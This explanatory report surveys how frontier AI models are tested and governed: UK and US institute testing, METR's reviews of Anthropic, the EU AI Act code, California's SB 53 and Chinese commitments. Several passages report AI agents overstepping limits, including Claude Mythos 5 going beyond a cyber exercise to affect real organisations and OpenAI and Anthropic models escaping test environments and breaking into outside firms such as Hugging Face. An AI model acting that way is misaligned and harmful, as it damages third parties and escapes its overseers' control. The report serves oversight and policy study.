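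Singh and colleagues propose that Switzerland open talks on an international institution, modelled on CERN, to audit AI models independently. Countries and start-ups that cannot pay for such testing could use its results. Singh and colleagues see little interest among the leading AI powers in a global watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, so an institution that only tests and publishes might be easier to agree on. It would still need access to the models, which developers would have to grant voluntarily unless a government required it.

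## Testing of models by governments and outside evaluators

Governments already test models with developers' consent. The practice goes back to 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, when national leaders and company executives discussed how to test the next generation of models. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's record of their conclusions, lists ten countries and the European Union, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China attended the summit but is not listed.

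The participants agreed that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release. Governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models developed in their own countries. They planned to invest in public testing, work towards shared standards, and pass on results to other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely.

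The text is a chair's statement that Britain wrote to record the outcome, and nobody signed it. No company promises in it to hand over a model, and it does not specify how long testers should have, which version they should see, or what should happen if they find something dangerous. In a press release the same day, the UK government (2023) described the understanding as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models were safe. Governments gained a role in determining whether a model was dangerous, but companies still decided whether to release it.

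### From an understanding to agreements

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. Its first task was to prepare to test the models due for release in 2024. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator. In about two years, it studied more than 30 frontier systems, looking at their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, among other things.

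The United States set up its own institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. That autumn the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. The agreements were more specific than the Bletchley text because each named a company and a testing body, but a company could still withdraw.

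The American institute's future was also uncertain. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and gave it a greater focus on national security. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, from the spring of 2026, mentions a bill in Congress that would formally authorise CAISI. Without such a law, a later administration could easily close it.

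In November 2024 the institutes met in San Francisco as an international network. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. This is nearly the Bletchley list, with Kenya added and Germany and Italy represented only through the EU. The network lets members compare methods and run joint exercises. It has no models of its own to test and cannot require companies to provide them, so each member has only the access it has arranged for itself.

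### One test from start to finish

In November 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks without harming anyone. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing the range, called Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier AISI ranges had contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had no planted way in.

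AISI tested a version of the model that was not yet public. The testing lasted from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The model's cyber safeguards, which are meant to stop it from helping with attacks, were off. This makes sense for measuring ability, because a model's refusal to attack a network is little evidence of whether it could. It also means that the test did not measure how well the safeguards work.

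AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models, and Constantin adds the times and costs:

| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped the models. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". As recently as April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

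Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can hack this network, since a model with a true success rate of 75% would have had only about a 3% chance of succeeding every time. They are weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start, both of which made the task easier than a real attack. Neither seems enough to explain why Astra did so much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, but the results don't show that the model could hack a company with alert defenders in 15 hours.

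AISI published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. Network defenders therefore learned of them only after the model was on sale, although the version on sale had its safeguards switched on.

This result was about as bad as a result on this range could be, but it triggered nothing by itself. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" rating for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, and AISI concluded that its own results supported the rating for both Astra models. OpenAI's own framework sets the duties that come with the rating. If AISI had found a Critical model that OpenAI rated lower, it could have told the company, warned ministers and published its findings, but it could not have stopped the launch.

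AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other developers' models later. Until it does, the results don't establish whether OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous or OpenAI was just the first to submit to a hard test. A developer that volunteers early gets the alarming headlines, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

### When the test itself does harm

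Testing a model's dangerous abilities can also cause harm. In another AISI exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, as was then its standard practice, and the cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

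AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August 2026 and no longer enables internet access by default. Anthropic published its own investigation in October, and an independent report came out alongside it. The public now has several accounts of a failure that embarrassed both the developer and the tester. But no treaty or statute specified who should warn the people affected, or by when. An international testing body would need to settle this before it accepted its first model.

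### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The Astra test confirmed a rating that OpenAI had already given itself. Outside testing matters more when the evaluator disagrees with the company. The clearest recent examples of such disagreement come from METR, the non-profit that also tracks safety frameworks.

METR's access to companies and their models varied widely over 2026. In February and March, it ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In June, before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) had much less access. It could send the model tasks over an ordinary software connection, and Anthropic supplied a little extra information. METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish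 an upper limit on the model's abilities, because too few of its tasks were hard enough. It still judged the model likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on information from Anthropic.

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was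 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, since the review was not flattering. But under such terms, readers can trust a favourable review only if they assume the company would also have allowed an unfavourable one.

A larger assessment followed in November, under newer terms that put evaluators inside Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, the evaluators did the work of about two and a half full-time employees there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

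METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The public cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

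Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a serious one, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress would help others do the same, and faster progress everywhere is one of METR's concerns. But the same reason could be given for withholding almost any commercially valuable fact, and outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public or Anthropic's lead. METR also found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts who might have read it differently will not be able to see it.

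The public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report differ in how much they disclose about AI's effect on the company's research speed. In the public one, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but wrote that it had not yet reached a doubling. In the private one, it put its central estimate at just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was not false, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

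METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, so it was not quite conceding that METR had been right about July. Still, an outside body with good access had publicly questioned a company's reading of its own threshold, which nobody could have done from published documents alone.

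Such access is still voluntary. Anthropic invited METR in and could decline to do so next year. A government agency with a legal right to the evidence could read the redacted parts and keep them secret from competitors. This would address Anthropic's stated concern, and METR would no longer be the only outside reader.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on people inside a company who talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

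OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

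The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still reveal something the company has forbidden, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more readily when the disclosure is unwelcome. The published accounts do not establish whether either happened.

The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. METR's November assessment of Anthropic relied partly on about fifteen interviews, and a researcher who has just seen three people at a rival firm lose their jobs may well say less. The evaluator would probably never notice the omissions. Companies could reduce the problem with little effort by agreeing with each evaluator, in writing and in advance, what staff may disclose and that the company will not punish anyone who stays within those limits. A law protecting such disclosures would be firmer, since a company could not rewrite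 it.

### Washington's private framework

Until 2026 the US government mostly asked to examine models, but that spring it also began trying to influence who could use them. The White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, apparently because officials feared that people would misuse its hacking abilities and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. Transformer reported that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no concrete thresholds for when to do so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that risked worsening its already poor relationship with the government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

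President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in early June, and by the beginning of August officials had drawn up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Between those dates, government restrictions interrupted access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and the generally available Fable 5.

On 4 August the White House discussed the framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that companies would be expected to give the government access to a model at least 30 days before its release. This would reportedly apply only to models with the most advanced hacking abilities. The meeting came shortly after models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments, and some members of Congress were calling for a government "kill-switch".

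Thirty days would be much better than the four days AISI spent testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers could build new tasks when a model beat the old ones, and the company would have time to fix what they found. But if reports about the framework's scope are right, it would not cover a model whose main danger was that it could help make biological weapons or speed up AI research. METR's most important finding about Anthropic would fall outside it.

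The government did not publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". There are good reasons to keep secret the details of any weakness that testers find, and also the test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them. Those reasons don't apply to the criteria for choosing models or the length of the review. Even OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had asked for "defined criteria, timelines", and outsiders cannot tell whether the companies got them.

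### Whether such testing is still voluntary

Submitting a model is voluntary on paper, and a company that refuses to do so for 30 days breaks no law. But its executives know that the government making the request asked Anthropic to hold back one model and then interrupted access to two others. As the government uses its powers more often, it has less need to mention them. A company that expects to suffer for refusing has less of a choice than "voluntary" implies.

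There are arguments for this pressure. Congress had passed no law on the subject, and an official can act in an afternoon by telephone. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim called the White House's improvised intervention extremely sub-optimal, but he also argued that private companies should not decide alone who gets abilities that matter to national security.

Informal pressure is nevertheless a poor substitute for a binding rule. A statute would have a published threshold, apply to Anthropic's rivals on the same terms, and let a company challenge a decision in court. Informal pressure gives the company none of these protections, and it gives the public no assurance because officials can apply or relax it quietly. A government could also treat a developer's models more harshly than equally dangerous ones from a company it is on better terms with. This worry is plausible, since the Trump administration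 had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk even while it was reportedly preparing guidance to let agencies use Mythos.

The American arrangement carries more obligation in practice than its wording implies. Outsiders cannot judge its precision, and it delegates nothing to anyone independent of the government. It also works only where the United States has power over developers, so a Chinese developer has no reason to give Washington access to an unreleased model for 30 days.

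### Countries without an institute

Most countries that use these models have no means of testing them. The Bletchley participants gave the leading role in testing to governments where developers are based and planned to share results with countries where a model would be used, which would include nearly every country for a popular chatbot. They also intended, "as appropriate", to help developing countries build the ability to test models, but neither plan entitled any country to test results.

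How much other countries gain from testing depends largely on what the testers publish. When AISI reported on Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences, and a bank in Lima could read the warning on the same day as a bank in Leeds. The bank in Lima had not paid for the test, and AISI lost nothing by sharing the result. But Peru had no say in what AISI tested. It could not, for instance, have the safeguards tested with requests in Spanish or Quechua, and it learned AISI's results only after the model had gone on sale.

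The American framework offers such countries much less. A foreign government cannot tell from a secret review whether a model passed, what the reviewers looked for, or whether they considered anyone outside the United States. Its hospitals and companies could also lose access to a model because of a decision in Washington that nobody had explained to them.

Britain shows that a country can get access to American models without having power over the companies that make them. In return, AISI offers developers skilled staff, difficult tests and a reputation that makes its confirmation valuable. Few governments could afford to build a similar institute, and developers would not welcome 190 separate institutes asking for an unreleased model at the same time. Smaller countries would probably do better to share an institute, as Singh and colleagues propose, or to pay an existing one to test for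 what they need to know.

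## Codes of practice from the G7 and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute can test only the models that developers choose to share. In August 2026 the European Union's AI Office gained a legal right to demand access to models, and it judges developers partly by a code of practice that most leading developers signed voluntarily. The Group of Seven (G7) had published a similar code almost three years earlier, but no law supports it.

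### The Hiroshima code

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and started talks on AI that were named after Hiroshima, where the leaders had met. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, the talks produced the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code describes itself as "voluntary guidance".

The code lists eleven actions. Eight of them roughly match the White House commitments of that July, such as testing models before release, guarding them against theft and marking AI-made content. The other three are to publish policies on risk management, to help develop technical standards, and to protect personal data and intellectual property. Inflection, which had signed the White House commitments, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on them and extended them beyond the United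 States. The code therefore added little to what the White House signatories had already promised. It also has no equivalent of the risk thresholds that companies promised in Seoul the following year.

### What companies report to the OECD

The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies were following the code, and the OECD opened a questionnaire in February 2025. A company describes how it identifies and manages risks, secures its systems, governs itself, labels AI-made content and supports safety research, and the OECD publishes the answers. The company attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge and must report again at least every 12 months, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

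The OECD first published reports from 19 organisations, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a total of 25 for the first round. A second version of the questionnaire opened in May 2026, when the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it. The next analysis will cover reports that arrived by 1 September. The pledges are not directly comparable with the 25 reports, because some of the companies may never file. The new version is also meant to attract small and medium-sized firms, so the number of reports could double without any more frontier developers taking part.

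When the framework opened, thirteen companies had promised to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI. Most of the others, such as Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank, were Japanese, which probably reflects Japan's role in creating the code.

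Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 of the first reports for the OECD. According to Zawya's summary, *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks. Large technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, and few other organisations used watermarks or similar tools.

These findings come from companies' own reports, and the companies that volunteered to report may well be more careful than those that did not. A review by UDLAP, a Mexican university, recommended tighter guidance to make the reports easier to compare, and more information about audits to help readers distinguish what a company does from what it intends to do. It also found that only about half of the people working in the field had heard of the framework, and few of those understood it well. This weakens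 the main incentive to report, since a company gains little credit from customers who do not know the reports exist.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's code accompanies the AI Act, a law whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Every company that offers such a model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the developer must also evaluate and secure the model, reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents.

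The Act sets out these further duties in only a few lines. Independent experts, with Bengio among the chairs, wrote a code that describes in detail how to fulfil them. It appeared on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to the most advanced models.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. For each model, it must examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It analyses how likely and how severe each danger is, partly by testing the model, and compares the results with criteria it set in advance. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report justifying this decision, and it must keep watching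 for problems afterwards.

A company still sets its own criteria, as under the Seoul commitments, but it can no longer leave out loss of control. The code also makes external evaluation the norm, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Most importantly, someone outside the company receives its reasoning and can disagree with it.

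### Why a company would sign

A developer that does not sign the voluntary code must still comply with the Act and demonstrate compliance through other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, which the Commission and the member states' representatives have confirmed is adequate for this purpose. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a smaller administrative burden and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when setting a fine.

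The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No Chinese developer is among them. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework but never did. Under the code, it will have to give one to the AI Office if any of its models crosses the systemic-risk threshold, although the public may see only a summary.

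Meta refused to sign the EU code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The first complaint is a little odd, since companies sign largely to reduce legal uncertainty. The second has some merit. For example, the Act requires developers to test their most advanced models, but the expectation that outsiders will take part comes mainly from the code. Meta avoided such additions by not signing, but it has the same legal duties as its rivals and has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods satisfy them.

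xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google had reservations too but signed everything. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi also reported. Meta's refusal is fairly good evidence against that.

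### The AI Office's powers and their first use

For the first year, the AI Office could only engage with developers informally. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

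The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but not the duties of general-purpose developers or the powers to enforce them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A further regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and how a company can defend itself before a fine is imposed. A shortage of staff may limit the Office more than a lack of powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

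The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of the most advanced models had to answer additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists some of the subjects: how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

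Under the White House commitments, a company could withhold evidence about its security because publishing it would help thieves. The AI Office can ask for this evidence in confidence, so a company can no longer withhold it for that reason. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can repeat it and then impose a fine.

Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer. Each company gave the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). An evaluator that relied on voluntary disclosure would have had only the first set of documents. Both companies faced an inquiry even though they had signed the full code.

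By early December the Commission was preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened them. Faisal (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, writes in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that they could begin that month or in January.

The cases may depend on whether the Act applies to tests at all. It excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the incidents. However, the Act also requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would mean very little there if nothing before release counted. The code covers a model's whole life, but the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. If the lawyers are right, the companies have promised to control the risk of a model escaping from a laboratory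 before release, but the Act does not require them to do so.

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Twenty-seven states have imposed duties on American developers without needing the United States to join a treaty. A developer can avoid these duties by keeping a model out of the EU, but that means giving up a large market. A small country could not use this method, because a developer could leave its market with little loss.

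### California's law

California has independently taken a similar approach with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The act applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

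Several of these duties began as voluntary promises:

| Subject | Voluntary promise | EU code of practice | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one (Seoul) | Give it to the AI Office | Publish it and follow it |
| Reports on new models | Publish abilities and limits (White House) | Justify the release to the AI Office | Publish a report on release |
| Dangerous incidents | Work towards sharing information (White House) | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
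| Outside testing | Explain how outsiders are involved, if at all (Seoul) | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Unacceptable risk | Do not develop or deploy the model (Seoul) | Do not proceed | Whatever the company's own framework says |

Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the California law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, although a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might cost it more in lost customers.

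Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that California's law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's model. A likely reason is that the law counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. In Europe, by contrast, OpenAI notified the authorities of the same break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv.

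California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, investigated anyway, serving a subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026 and suing the company in November. His *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The lawsuit is not necessarily the first use of SB 53, because a prosecutor can also bring a claim about misleading the public under ordinary consumer law.

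### Did the companies write their own rules?

Voluntary frameworks gave legislators a text to copy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tried out thresholds, tests and safeguards before any law required them, so officials who had never trained a model could see what was workable. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) defends the division of labour in the California law, under which companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise, while the government checks their claims and collects evidence for stricter rules later. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

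Voluntary commitments did not lead the European Union to legislate. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and EU governments gave it their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that companies announced the Seoul commitments. The voluntary frameworks supplied much of the detail in the code, but the Act already contained the duty to reduce systemic risk.

The objection to writing companies' promises into law is that the law then requires only what companies had already agreed to do. California offers some support for this. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill by Wiener in 2024, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it. The law may also penalise caution, because a company that publishes a strict framework can be fined for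 failing to follow it, while a rival with a vague framework faces much less risk of a fine.

The European Union's code appears to go beyond existing practice. Outside experts wrote it, although companies commented on the drafts, and Meta complained that it went too far. The AI Office can also reject a company's judgement that a risk is acceptable, and this power is the main thing missing in California.

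SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The law required Anthropic to publish and justify the change, which the company did, but not to keep the promise.

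## Commitments by Chinese developers

No Chinese developer has signed the EU code of practice, and only three signed the Seoul commitments. Yet Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. An international arrangement without these companies would not cover their models, and people who wanted to misuse AI could use those instead.

### How close the models are to the frontier

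In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models and was free to download (Forlini, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that a later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

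Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* give similar figures for general ability and somewhat longer lags for hacking:

| Estimate | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
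| AISI, on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a 6-to-10-month lag in hacking through most of 2025, so that gap has probably narrowed. The estimates cover only released models, and developers in either country may have stronger ones they haven't released.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over AISI's hardest test network in every completed run, went on sale in mid-November 2026. If open models remain six or seven months behind, anybody will be able to download a model that hacks about as well by around June 2027, when delegates gather for the Geneva summit. Open models can already do damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

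Open models help defenders too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked it. Its chief executive told the UN Security Council that it used an open Chinese model instead, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models in July, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia signed a letter defending open models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also opposed a ban, but he wanted stronger safety testing for all models, open and closed, and doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

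### The record of the Seoul signatories

Zhipu, which now also calls itself Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit. 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. None of the three had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR, and Zhipu still had none in July 2026. Twelve of the seventeen signatories from other countries had published one.

Zhipu has released the weights of GLM-5.3 without publishing the risk threshold it promised in Seoul. This failure matters most because GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

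DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot never signed the Seoul commitments. The organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) argues that not signing did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign by the Paris summit, but most did not.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

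Seven months after the Seoul summit, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed their own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance led the effort, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, announced it. According to Singer, sixteen of the seventeen had not made such commitments before; the exception was presumably Zhipu.

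Much of the content resembles the Seoul text, and some of the wording is identical. The companies promised to red-team their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to create internal structures responsible for security. They also promised to research the risks of large models and to use AI to address global problems, both of which appear in the White House commitments.

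The Chinese text is stronger on security, with fuller requirements for data and critical infrastructure, and on open-source projects, with a specific line on safety measures. That line is particularly relevant to companies that release their model weights.

It mainly lacks Seoul's emphasis on red lines and on stopping when a model reaches one, so a company could keep every promise Singer describes and still release a model it knew to be very dangerous. Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive at a time when it wanted to show that it embraced AI, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic.

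Companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, but DeepSeek did not sign it. Not signing did not formally withdraw DeepSeek's earlier promise, but the commitments are considerably weaker without renewed support from the country's best-known developer.

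### What the companies test and disclose

The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published at the same conference by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Neither is a commercial developer. AI Frontiers describes the framework as a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier systems. The laboratory also published results from its own risk evaluations. The framework makes it harder for Zhipu or DeepSeek to claim that nobody in China knows how to write such a document, but it does not oblige either company to use it.

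Chinese institutions have continued to expand testing. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, a state-backed testing body added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, and the main AI standards body set up a working group on AI safety. In July 2026, Concordia AI launched the second version of a platform that monitors frontier model risks, and reported in *AI Safety in China* that several models had crossed a key threshold.

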